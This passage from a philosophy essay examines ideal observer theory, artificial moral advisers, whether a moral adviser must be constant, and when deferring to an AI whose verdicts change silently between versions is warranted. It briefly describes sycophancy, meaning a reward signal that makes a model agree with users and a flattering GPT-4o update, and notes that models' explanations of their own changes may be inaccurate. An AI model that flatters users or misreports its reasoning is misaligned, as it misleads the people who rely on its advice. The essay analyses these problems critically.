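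Critics also point out that people make moral judgments without caring how a hypothetical observer would react. This is a difficulty for an account of what those people mean, but not for using the observer's traits to assess judgments afterwards.

The charge of circularity is more serious, and Taliaferro reports that critics make it against both uses. Calling impartiality ideal seems to presuppose a moral view. A definition of morality can't rest on such a view, but a standard can start from agreed points, such as that a judge should not hear her own brother's case. The problem returns if we add wisdom to the list of traits because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who aren't wise have no idea what an ideally wise observer would choose. The standard is therefore useful only if we can recognise its traits without already knowing the right verdict.

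There is also a positive argument for using the observer as a standard. Taliaferro notes that it would be peculiar to disapprove of an act while believing that one would approve of it if one were impartial, better informed and aware of how it affected everyone involved. In a passage that Kawall quotes, Brandt credited Firth's theory with explaining why we seek advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people. It also explains why we abandon earlier opinions that we now attribute to self-interest or ignorance.

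To criticise an AI adviser without settling the case, we need only assume that a judge with more of the ideal observer's traits is more likely to be right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts often changed with the narrator, which is evidence against the models' impartiality even if we don't know which verdicts were correct.

### When ideal observers disagree

Firth's definition refers to what *any* ideal observer would feel, so an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong if every one would disapprove. If some would approve and others disapprove, the act is neither right nor wrong.

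Nothing in the list of traits obviously rules this out. Two observers could know all the same facts, imagine them equally vividly and have no stake in the outcome. But since both would be normal human beings in other respects, they could still differ in temperament or upbringing. One might care more about the father's trust in his daughter, and the other about the danger he is in. Hume had already allowed for something similar in matters of taste. He thought a young man may prefer Ovid and an older one Tacitus without either being at fault.

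Brandt replied to Firth in a 1955 paper that a relativist version could keep most of the theory's other features. A moral statement would still concern how an informed and impartial observer would react, but its truth could differ from one person or group to another. This version deals with the possibility of disagreement but gives up Firth's absolutism. The siblings' statements might then both be true if they referred to different observers.

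Charles Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect ideal observers to disagree. Much ordinary disagreement comes from missing facts, self-interest or a failure to imagine someone else's position, and an ideal observer has none of these failings. If the daughter fears her father's anger and her brother stands to inherit the house, removing those influences could bring the siblings closer to agreement. But this explains only some disagreements. Others might remain after all such influences were removed, and Firth's analysis requires ideal observers to be unanimous.

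Thomas Carson, quoted by Ben-Moshe, suggested that ideal observers might agree on some moral issues and not on others. The theory would then fall between extreme objectivism, on which every moral question has one answer for everyone, and extreme relativism, on which none does. This seems the most defensible of the three responses, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how every perfectly informed human being would react to every case. Ideal observers might all condemn torture for amusement but disagree about the promise. In that case, presenting either the March or the July version of the assistant's verdict as true for everyone would be an overstatement.

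### Knowing what an ideal observer would say

Even a unanimous panel of ideal observers would be of little help if we couldn't tell what they thought. Sayre-McCord formulated this objection in 1994 while explaining why Hume preferred a more modest standard, and Kawall notes that Sayre-McCord presented it as Hume's concern rather than his own. An ideal observer would take into account subtle and long-term effects that no human being can trace. People would therefore disagree about its verdict just as they disagree about those effects, and they would have no common standard for settling disputes.

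Kawall replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions and don't have to share its point of view, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation. Our predictions need to be reliable but not certain, since most philosophers who study knowledge no longer think it requires certainty. Other moral theories face the same difficulty. Utilitarians struggle to foresee consequences, and Kantians struggle to determine which principles could serve as universal laws.

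Kawall grants the bare possibility that some obscure fact would reverse the observer's verdict, such as a white lie whose wrongness depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but he thinks we have no reason to take it seriously. People with admirable characters don't base their judgments on such facts, so we shouldn't expect a better-informed judge to do so either. He cites Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. Since Day was well informed and virtuous and thought her projects important, he argues, we have good grounds to think that a virtuous ideal observer would approve of them.

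Sometimes the missing information is ordinary, such as the hidden motives of a skilled liar. Kawall accepts that we may then get the answer wrong, but he distinguishes the right act from the act someone is justified in doing given what she could know. He adds that Hume's common point of view has the same problem. It also requires knowledge of people's characters, and two people can each believe they have reached it and still disagree.

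These replies show that people can sometimes know what the observer would say. The replies work best where good and informed people already agree, but few people need advice in those cases. In the care-home case, one admirable person might keep the promise and another might break it, so the siblings could not learn what an ideal observer would say by looking to people of good character. Ben-Moshe, who doubts some of Kawall's solutions, prefers to construct the standard from the experiences that members of a society share. That makes the judge less remote, although people still have to work out what it would approve of.

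The objection is weaker when the traits are used to compare real judges. We can discover that an adviser ignored a fact or favoured the person telling the story even if we do not know what an omniscient being would have concluded.

### The artificial moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu accept that no human can be an ideal observer, but propose that software could help people come closer to being one. Their artificial moral adviser would gather information, process it according to moral criteria the user provides, and recommend the option that best meets those criteria. Someone who cares about animals might ask it for a restaurant that doesn't serve intensively farmed meat. Users who can't state their principles could answer questions about particular situations, and the software would work out a set of rules from their answers.

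The adviser keeps three of Firth's traits with small changes. It is dispassionate and consistent, and it is disinterested unless the user instructs it to favour someone. It collects only information that is relevant by the user's own criteria, so it does not need to be omniscient or omnipercipient, although it should process far more of that information than a person could. The software is not a normal human being, so Giubilini and Savulescu apply that requirement to the software and its user together, with the user supplying whatever the software lacks.

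The largest departure from Firth is that the adviser is not absolutist. Its statement "you ought to do x" is short for "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x". A daughter who put keeping her word above everything else and a brother who put safety first could therefore receive opposite recommendations without contradiction. Giubilini and Savulescu defend this as respecting people's autonomy, and call the result quasi-relativistic because users would not have complete freedom. Moral experts would set basic filters, for example to stop the software from recommending killing or theft. Users could also choose from versions that experts prepared for particular outlooks, such as Catholic or utilitarian.

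Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the filters would sometimes give bad results, because stealing can be justified to save someone from starving. They consider such cases rare, and think that users who knew about the limitation would be no worse off than without the adviser. The filters also mean that the system's values are never entirely the user's. Whoever selects the experts has some control over which recommendations are possible.

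*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system of several language-model agents that builds on this proposal. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the objection that such advisers can't embody stable and universal principles because moral values change with experience and culture. This counts more against Firth's absolutism than against software that takes its criteria from each user, but it does raise the question of when a user's recorded values have gone out of date. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that advice improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, instead of merely telling them how to act.

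Giubilini and Savulescu also expect some recommendations to seem wrong to users, and think this is useful. A utilitarian who learns that her principles require her to give away most of her income might revise the principles, or decide to give more than she had planned. They describe this mutual adjustment of principles and judgments as a search for reflective equilibrium. The process works because the recommendation follows from the user's own principles. If the recommendation came from a software update instead, she might revise her principles in response to a change that had nothing to do with them.

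Their account of consistency has the same difficulty, because it requires the same output only when the moral criteria stay the same. In the care-home case, neither sibling gave the assistant any criteria, so its verdict depended on values from its training and instructions. When the developer changed those values between March and July, the criteria changed too, so the assistant could give the siblings opposite answers and still be consistent under this definition.

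## Whether a good judge must be constant

Even if the assistant in the care-home case is consistent in Giubilini and Savulescu's sense, most people who saw both of its answers would think something had gone wrong. They would expect constancy, which means reaching the same verdict at different times when the case and the evidence are the same.

### What constancy requires

Let V(c, e, t) be the verdict that a judge gives at time t on case c with evidence e. The judge is constant if, for every case, every body of evidence and any two times,

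V(c, e, t₁) = V(c, e, t₂)

A language model can fail this test within a minute because its answers to the same question vary randomly. For a model, V therefore has to stand for how often it gives each verdict when asked the question many times. A model that answers "keep the promise" nine times out of ten in both March and July is constant, even though its individual answers sometimes differ.

The evidence includes everything the judge knows that bears on the case, not only the facts in the question. This matters when distinguishing constancy from other traits. Suppose three doctors must each decide whether to tell dying patients the truth when they ask. The first is a bigot who for forty years has told the truth to patients of his own religion and lied to the rest, because he thinks they can't face death with dignity. The second is a convert who used to lie to all her patients to spare them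 distress. Then she learned from their families that most had guessed the truth and spent their last weeks pretending not to know, and now she tells anyone who asks. The third tossed a coin on his first day at work, and because it came up heads, he has told every patient the truth ever since.

The bigot is constant but not impartial. He may even be consistent, since his verdicts all fit one odious principle. The third doctor is constant, consistent and impartial between patients, and he gives the same answer as the convert. But if the coin had come up tails, he would have lied to everyone just as reliably. If he had tossed a separate coin for each patient and recorded the results, he would have been constant but not consistent, because each patient would have received the same answer whenever she asked, but two patients in identical situations could have received different ones.

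The convert changed her verdict only after her evidence changed, so she still counts as constant under the definition. Constancy requires a judge to keep a verdict only while the evidence stays the same. A stubborn judge keeps a verdict even after the evidence has turned against it, as the bigot did if any of his patients gave him reason to think again.

### The argument for constancy

The case for expecting constancy of a moral adviser has two premises and two steps:

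1. Which verdict on a case is correct depends only on the morally relevant facts.
2. The date of the question is not a morally relevant fact, and neither is the adviser's version number.
3. So if the morally relevant facts are the same at two times, the correct verdict is the same.
4. So an adviser that gives incompatible verdicts at those times is wrong at least once.

The first premise is about correct verdicts, not the verdicts an adviser actually gives, which can depend on anything, including its system prompt. The philosopher David Enoch compares moral judgment to reading a watch, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong essay. We have reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be right. Few people would accept that a commercial product's verdict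 could likewise make it right to keep a promise. If it could, the March and July answers would each have been right on the day they were given, and the first premise would be false.

Some cases may have more than one acceptable answer. Perhaps the daughter could either keep her promise or move her father without doing wrong. An adviser could then suggest one option in March and the other in July without making a mistake. But the July advice was that she *must* keep the promise. If both options were permissible, that advice was false, and so was the March advice if it meant that she had to move him. Having several permissible options can therefore justify a change in what an adviser suggests, but not in its claims about what someone is required to do.

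Other cases may have no definite answer. A reader commenting on Gwern's essay suggests that two lives may be incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. A constant adviser could keep saying that such a question has no single answer. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) lists ten criteria for language models in morally important roles, including a similar one called metaethical awareness, the ability to acknowledge reasonable disagreement and the limits of one's own knowledge.

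Brophy rejects strict ethical consistency as a criterion because it can conflict with sensitivity to context. He prefers "normative integrity", a coherent commitment to a defined set of values, along with openness to correction. He argues that some variation reflects nuanced moral reasoning. That is plausible when the contexts differ, but it can't explain why two versions give opposite verdicts on the same identically worded case, because the context hasn't changed.

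Moral standards vary between periods and places, and this can be appropriate when people's situations differ, as Smith thought of national manners. Such variation need not conflict with the second premise. Dates can matter indirectly, because treatments, laws and customs change, but the morally relevant facts are then the new treatment or the new law. In the care-home case, nothing of this kind changed between March and July.

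An earlier verdict can change the case. If the daughter had acted on the March answer and her father had settled into the home, the question in July would have been whether to take him out again. An adviser could stand by everything it had said about the original promise and still advise her to leave him there.

The conclusion doesn't identify which verdict was wrong or show that anyone judged badly. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of changes in attitude that are clearly progress. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses that desire after learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The earlier desires rested on mistakes, but they may have been reasonable given what each person knew. A change of verdict therefore counts against a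 judge only if the judge learned nothing that could justify it.

It is hard to tell whether an AI model has learned anything of this kind. The developer may have trained the new version on more accounts by people who cared for a parent with dementia, which would give it more evidence in the sense of the definition. Or the developer may have added a reward signal that favours agreement with the user. Either change could produce the July answer, and the brother could not tell which one had done so from reading it.

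### A judge with nothing left to learn

Firth's ideal observer already knows every non-moral fact, so it could never change a verdict by learning. It also has no personal interests or distorting passions, which rules out most other causes of change. But it is otherwise a normal human being, and normal people's temperaments change with age, so its verdicts might still change. For example, Hume's young reader who prefers Ovid may well prefer Tacitus thirty years later.

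Firth's definition closes most of this gap because it refers to *any* ideal observer, including the same observer at thirty and at sixty. The observer would therefore react the same way at both ages on every question that has an answer. But if ideal observers could disagree about the father's promise, a single observer could also change its mind about it.

A judge with complete knowledge and the other ideal traits will thus be constant wherever there is a right answer. If she changes her verdict on such a question, she fell short of the ideal either before or after the change. A judge can also be constant without those traits, as the bigot is. Every real judge is ignorant of something, and if her verdicts never changed over a long career, we would suspect that she had stopped listening. We can reasonably ask her to give the same verdict until she learns something that bears on the case.

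### Whether the order of experience matters

This reasoning assumes that complete knowledge leads to the same verdict however the judge acquires it. In 1994 and 1995, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb gave reasons to doubt this while criticising ideal adviser theories, which concern what is good for a person, not what is right. These theories hold that something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. They refer to advice because the informed version may not want that thing for herself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), another LessWrong essay, gives the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. She has reason to look up when the film starts, but her informed self has no reason to because she already knows.

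The essay sets out several objections from Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). One is that a person's outlook changes over her life, so her informed self at twenty may give different advice from her informed self at fifty. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other. The claim that all her informed selves would agree is substantial and needs its own defence.

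Sobel also asks how the adviser would come to know what different lives are like. He argues that some lives can be judged only from the inside, and that living one can prevent someone from experiencing another without bias. An adviser that lives first as a hospice nurse and then as a currency trader may find the trading empty, whereas one that began as a trader might have found it thrilling and the hospice unbearable. Both advisers would have lived the same two lives, but they could still recommend different ones.

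The adviser could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next, then recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. He adds that the process might drive the adviser insane.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices that would change the person who makes them, such as between a religious life and a secular one. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, contrasts these with choosing an ice cream. A person's tastes will be the same whether she eats liquorice or peach, but someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay oblivious to them is choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser able to appreciate both lives fully might have to be so changeable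 that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible. He also points out that her criticism would not affect a theory that required only as much knowledge as the person herself could acquire.

Loeb's criticism is more practical. According to Gwern, Loeb argues that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that judgments about what is good may change with new information. Limiting the adviser to the science of the person's own day would avoid an endless search, but what was good for her would then depend implausibly on when she lived.

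Gwern replies that Sobel's argument relies on the adviser never making a mistake. An adviser that can make mistakes can contradict itself occasionally and still be useful. This reply works when the adviser is only a guide to what is good, as an AI assistant would be. It helps much less if the adviser's verdict is supposed to define what is good, because then the verdict cannot be wrong.

The LessWrong essay suggests simulating many versions of a person, informed from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain as a parliament. The proposal is part of a discussion of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The essay defends the parliament as a way to find out what someone values, not as a definition of value. One reader objected that if a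 vote doesn't settle whose interests should prevail between different people, it is unclear why it should settle this between versions of one person.

Yudkowsky responded to the problem of order in a comment, where he doubted that having lived a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he wouldn't want an adviser to give that opinion any weight. He thought the adviser should instead judge possible lives by his present values. He admitted that this mostly shifts the difficulty to working out which values those are. It also brings back the problem of too many voices, since present values change from year to year.

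The objections concern a person's own good, but they also apply to moral judgment to the extent that it relies on similar comparisons. To decide about the promise, an ideal observer has to appreciate both the father's dread of the care home and the daughter's exhaustion. If understanding one coloured its view of the other, the order in which it learned about them could affect its verdict. It would then never change its mind, but it would have held the opposite verdict just as constantly if it had learned the same things in a different order. Such an observer is somewhat like the doctor who tossed a coin, with a long education in place of the coin. The problem seems less serious for torture for amusement, because it is hard to imagine any order of experience that would lead the observer to accept it.

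### Resolving discrepancies

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to use changes of verdict without assuming that an ideal judge already exists. In "A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions" (1999), he asks what makes some conditions favourable for judging a property that we detect through our own responses. The standard example is colour. Defining favourable conditions as those in which people get the colour right would be circular. Merely listing them, such as daylight and healthy eyes, would not explain why they matter.

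Pettit's answer begins with what people do when their responses conflict. Suppose a jacket looks black in a shop and blue in the street. The buyer assumes its colour hasn't changed, so she decides that one appearance is misleading and looks for a cause. She finds that the shop's yellow lighting makes other blue things look black too. People treat disagreements with one another in the same way, and may discover that one of them is colour-blind. A factor counts as distorting if discounting it helps to resolve such discrepancies across times and persons. Conditions are favourable if they contain no factor that this practice would lead people to discount.

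On this account, constancy is a presumption that guides inquiry. The method works even if no judge is constant, because a change of verdict prompts a search for its cause. In the care-home case, people might find that a reward signal made the July version agree with whatever the user seemed to want. If discounting that influence also removed conflicts between versions on other cases, they would have grounds to reject the July verdict. They might instead find that the March version had underestimated how frightened people with dementia can be when they are moved. That error would then be the distorting factor, and the July verdict would stand.

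The method doesn't guarantee that people will discount the right things. A community of slaveholders could resolve its disagreement with an abolitionist by attributing his view to sentimentality. The method could require them to count everyone's interests, as in Ben-Moshe's reconstruction of Smith, but that requirement is itself moral, so the search for favourable conditions would no longer start from a morally neutral position. Moral discrepancies may also persist after people have discounted every distortion they can find. This rarely happens with colours, so the analogy is weakest for the questions on which people most need advice.

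### How people react when leaders change their moral minds

Many people seem to expect constancy without any such argument. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, tested how audiences respond when leaders abandon a moral position. In 15 studies with 5,552 participants, they compared leaders who changed their minds after defending a view on moral grounds with leaders who did so after defending it on pragmatic grounds, such as its economic effects. The scenarios included politicians' positions on the death penalty and same-sex marriage, according to the University of Utah, where Kreps worked. The researchers thought audiences might see a moral change of mind as hypocritical or as courageous.

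Participants judged leaders who had changed a moral stance more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than leaders who had changed a pragmatic one. The judgment was harsher when participants disagreed with the new view, but it persisted even among those who fully agreed with it. The researchers found some evidence that describing a transformative experience could make a leader seem more courageous, but it didn't make her seem less hypocritical.

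Kreps and colleagues explain the results by proposing that people hear a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a pragmatic one, and believe that such commitments shouldn't be broken. This ideal differs from the constancy that the argument supports, because a commitment is supposed to hold even when keeping it becomes inconvenient, whereas a judgment is supposed to respond to evidence. The convert who stopped lying to her patients did something suspect if her earlier view is treated as a commitment, but she did what a good doctor should if it is treated as a judgment.

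The participants may also have been suspicious because they knew so little. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, argues that a genuine change of mind is not hypocritical, and that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a sincere change from pandering. If so, the experiments show how people judge a moral change when they can't see the reasons for it. Users of an AI assistant often can't see those reasons either. But the experiments involved human leaders, and people may not take a model's verdict as a commitment at all.

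If users object when a model's moral views change, developers have an incentive to avoid visible changes. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, suggests that leaders' instinctive sense of this reaction could explain why they often avoid taking moral positions. A developer could similarly train its model to evade moral questions. It could also change the model's verdicts without telling anyone, since users can't object to a change they don't notice.

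## When deference is warranted, and what a silent change does to it

A silent change in an AI adviser affects its users differently, depending on how they use its answers.

### Deferring, taking advice and being persuaded

In March, the daughter in the care-home case reads that her father's safety should come first. If she adopts this verdict because the assistant gave it, she defers. The answer might also remind her that the neighbours may not find him a third time. If she then sees for herself that the danger outweighs the promise, she has been persuaded by a reason. She could also take the verdict as advice and weigh it alongside her own view and her brother's.

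In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference between deferring and seeing for oneself. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or point at the window so that she looks. She learns the same fact either way. But if she later discovers that Rahij is untrustworthy, she has reason to doubt that it was raining only if she took his word for it. Seeing for oneself doesn't require a competent speaker. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her paper, and the joke makes her notice a real mistake.

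The same asymmetry appears when an adviser changes its verdict. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, notes that someone who understands why a moral claim is true need not give it up when the person who first made it changes her mind. So the daughter still has any reason she grasped before an update. If she only deferred, her belief is as secure as her grounds for trusting the adviser.

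### What makes an adviser worth following

The best-known account of when one person should follow another's directives comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer is the normal justification thesis, which *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) reproduces. Someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following her directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. In terms of probability,

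P(you act on the right reasons | you follow her) > P(you act on the right reasons | you decide for yourself)

The comparison depends on the person and the subject. The same assistant could pass this test for someone who reasons carelessly about family duties and fail it for an experienced hospital ethicist. Raz adds that, on the subject in question, acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. This is probably true of choosing a medicine but may not be true of choosing a spouse.

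Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Knowing more than you about nutrition doesn't give a neighbour the right to forbid you dessert. This objection matters less for an AI adviser, because nobody thinks the siblings are obliged to obey it, and they only need to know whether they would do well to believe it.

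They can't find this out from Raz's inequality. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) addresses this problem by asking how a layperson can decide which of several rival experts is most credible. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Most of this evidence is weak or missing for an AI moral adviser. A model can argue fluently for either side. Agreement among several models counts for less if their developers trained them on much the same text, just as a guru gains little credibility when his followers repeat what he taught them. No institution awards credentials for moral wisdom. Developers have an interest in giving users answers they like, whether or not the answers are right.

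The past record looks more promising, but it is hard to establish for moral advice. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the day. No such event will show the daughter that her promise was binding. She can check whether the assistant got the facts right and noticed considerations she had missed, and whether she still endorses its earlier advice after living with the results. That is some evidence, but it takes months to gather, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

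### The dispute over moral deference

Some philosophers think that people should not defer on moral questions even to a reliable adviser. They object to pure deference, in which someone accepts a moral verdict on another's word even though she has all the relevant non-moral facts. Deference is impure when she accepts the verdict only because the adviser has more of those facts. If the daughter relies on the assistant because it has more information about how people with dementia cope with a move, her deference is impure, and the objection doesn't apply.

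Sarah McGrath's doubts, as Fileva reports them, are partly about knowledge. There may be no moral experts, or we may be unable to tell who they are. McGrath also argued that our discomfort with pure deference suggests that we don't believe in moral facts. If we did, asking someone who knew them better should seem as natural as asking a doctor about a rash. Fileva replies that deference doesn't require certified experts, since most of us know someone wiser than we are about some moral matters. But we usually recognise a wise friend by watching her for years, so this reply is less help to someone using a two-month-old model.

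Alison Hills has probably the best argument against moral deference. Testimony can give someone a true moral belief, and even knowledge, without an understanding of why it is true, and a responsible person needs that understanding. Suppose a reliable adviser tells the brother that the promise is binding. He knows what to do tonight, but if his father starts a fire in the kitchen next week, he won't know whether the promise still holds. He also can't explain to his sister why she should keep it.

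Fileva thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because we also rely on our own intuitions without understanding them. Most people judge some trolley cases differently from others without being able to say why, and few philosophers object. She traces the unease about deference to our commitment to governing our moral life together, which requires each person to do some of the reasoning.

Paulina Sliwa, however, argues that deference is no worse in morality than elsewhere. If a man needs someone to tell him that burning cats for fun is wrong, the problem is his ignorance, just as it would be if he had to ask whether two and two make four. Fileva answers that we also expect people to think through difficult moral questions for themselves. It would be odd to let a friend decide whether you should keep your promises, in a way that it isn't odd to let her calculate the tip.

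David Enoch's case for deference is harder to reject. He argues that when the moral stakes are high, as when someone must decide whether a war is just, getting the answer right can matter more than whatever is wrong with deferring. In the care-home case, the father would suffer much of the harm from his daughter's mistake. If an adviser were more likely to be right than she was, her wish to work out the answer alone would be a poor reason to expose her father to a greater risk of being wronged.

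These positions differ less than they seem to. Hills allows exceptions, and Fileva defends only a presumption against moral deference, which special reasons can overcome. Enoch's argument supplies such a reason, but only if the adviser is more reliable than the person asking. So even someone who accepts his argument needs evidence that an AI model is more reliable than they are before deferring to it.

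### The argument from silent change

The need for evidence leads to an argument against deferring to an adviser that changes without notice:

1. A person is warranted in deferring to an adviser on a kind of question only if she has good evidence that this adviser is reliable on such questions.
2. An AI user's evidence often comes from her experience with an earlier version, or from other people's tests of it.
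3. Evidence about the earlier version supports the reliability of the present one only if she has good reason to think that the two are alike in whatever affects their verdicts.
4. A silent change to something that affects verdicts breaks this link.
5. So after such a change, a user who relies on the old evidence is no longer warranted in deferring until something restores the link or she obtains evidence about the new version.

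*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes its definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. An authority must be in a substantially better position than the person who relies on it, in a particular domain and *at a particular time*. So a model that was an authority in March may not be one in July.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because the user's evidence looks the same as before. Suppose someone secretly replaces your thermometer with one that looks identical. You aren't to blame for trusting it, and some philosophers would say your trust remains justified until you learn of the swap. But the old thermometer's accuracy is not evidence that the new one is accurate. If it is, you are lucky. On this view, the user's deference can be blameless even though the link has been broken.

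A well-informed user, by contrast, knows that developers sometimes change models without announcing it. She therefore has reason to doubt the link even when nothing has changed, which weakens her grounds for deference. If developers reliably announced every relevant change, she could trust the link until the next announcement.

How much a change weakens the evidence depends on what changed, since some updates barely affect a model's moral preferences and others reverse some of them. A user who doesn't know about an update, or knows only that one happened, can't tell which kind it was.

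### Why being told may not be enough

Users who are told about a change may still not understand it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when human experts who inspect a system can't say why, in general, the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. This differs from the more familiar difficulty of explaining why a single version produced a given output.

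In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets a diagnosis. After the system is updated, she sees a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, but the system returns a different diagnosis. The newer version's diagnosis isn't necessarily better. To choose sensibly between the two, the doctor may need to know what changed in the system's reasoning.

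Updates also disrupt what users have learned about when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that the joint accuracy of people and a machine fell sharply after an update and recovered as people adjusted. But people need feedback to adjust. The doctor may eventually see whether her patients recover, while the siblings might never agree on whether moving their father was right.

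Hatherley considers explanations that compare versions, such as why the system gave one answer in March and another in July. These explanations could only approximate the real difference and might be reassuring rationalisations. The same caution applies to asking the assistant itself. The July version can fluently explain why it differs from the March version, but its explanation may not match what the developer's changes did.

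### The clinic whose doctors change

One reply to the argument is that the track record belongs to the developer, not to the version. Similarly, a patient who has done well at a clinic for ten years has some reason to trust a new doctor there, because her experience suggests that the clinic hires competent people and supervises them.

This reply is partly right, because evidence about an institution can support trust in something it has just produced. But that evidence must then cover how the institution handles replacements. To trust an assistant on these grounds, a user would need reason to believe that its developer checks each new version's moral advice and withholds versions that give worse advice. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is evidence on both sides, since the company released it and then withdrew it within days.

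The comparison with a clinic also favours being open about version changes. Patients can see that they have a new doctor, and she can read her predecessor's notes and explain why she would change the treatment. In the care-home case, the AI kept the same name, and the July version had no record of the advice given in March.

Hatherley discusses the objection that this complaint applies a double standard, since human experts also change their advice without explaining why. He agrees that unexplained changes in human advice can also cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment for hospital staff changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. But he thinks machine learning systems are more worrying because small updates can alter their outputs dramatically, the systems can affect millions of decisions at once, and unlike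 human experts, they can't answer questions about the change. The last difference is less clear for chat assistants, which do answer questions, though not always accurately.

### Better on average

Another reply is that developers usually release new versions because they perform better. If the July version is more reliable overall than the March version, a user who trusted the old one has more reason to trust the new one, and she may not need to know what changed.

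Good evidence of this kind would restore the warrant for deference. The argument's conclusion still stands, because even on this reply users need evidence about the new version, and the reply only adds a place they might get it. The evidence would also have to concern moral advice, so a higher score in programming wouldn't help the siblings. A higher score on a moral test would help only if the test had a defensible standard for which answers are better.

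Even a real average improvement can hide losses. Hatherley points out that one can measure reliability across a whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, and that the comparisons may come out differently. He also describes a compatibility score devised by Bansal and colleagues, which tracks how many of the old version's correct answers survive an update:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

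Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85, but both are right in only 68. Then C is 68/80, or 0.85. The average has improved, but the new version is wrong in 12 cases where users could rely on the old one. Developers can train for higher compatibility, though this usually reduces the overall improvement. They also need to know the right answers to calculate C. Hatherley notes that these are sometimes missing even in medicine, and for contested moral questions they are missing almost by definition.

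### Whether users weigh the reasons afresh

The remaining reply is that users can read the new version's reasons and judge them. If the reasons are good, it doesn't matter which version wrote them or how reliable it is. This is true, but a user who judges the reasons has stopped deferring. Anyone who makes this reply therefore concedes the conclusion about deference and is recommending another way to use the adviser.

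*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments, with participants in Britain, on whether people actually use AI advice this way. The experiments used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, a man has promised to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200, then discovers that he could get $300 for it online.

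The researchers had GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each side of each dilemma. One passage about the laptop praised the trust that comes from keeping a promise, and the other praised the extra $100 and suggested that the uncle would understand. The same model snapshot produced both, so a persuasive set of reasons doesn't guarantee that the model would have chosen that side on its own.

In the first experiment, 189 participants read advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a scale from −50, the selfish option, to 50, the altruistic one. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points closer to the selfish option after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but his advice didn't detectably influence them more.

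The second experiment tested the effect of a track record more directly. Its 490 participants first answered one of two dilemmas, then tried out a supposed experimental model called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useful advice. The others got advice that looked useful but wasn't, such as responding to lazy teammates with daily interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the good adviser's answers 38.0 on average and the bad adviser's −33.4. Everyone then saw ordinary advice on their original dilemma and answered that dilemma again.

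Participants' answers changed by 18.5 points on average, and the adviser's earlier performance made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 5.3 points larger for the bad adviser, but this could easily be chance. Participants who had just seen evidence that the adviser was unreliable didn't visibly discount its next answer.

These results alone don't show deference, because people can be persuaded by good reasons from a bad source. The third experiment, with 663 participants, therefore varied the reasons. Everyone received advice to choose the selfish option. One group read the original reasons, another read a recommendation with no reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, including a claim that laptops become sentient and resent being sold too cheaply.

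The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Recommendations with good reasons had no detectably greater effect, while those with absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one answer at a time, following a recommendation if it seems good enough and contains no obvious warning signs. They are cautious about the absurd reasons' opposite effect because they hadn't predicted it.

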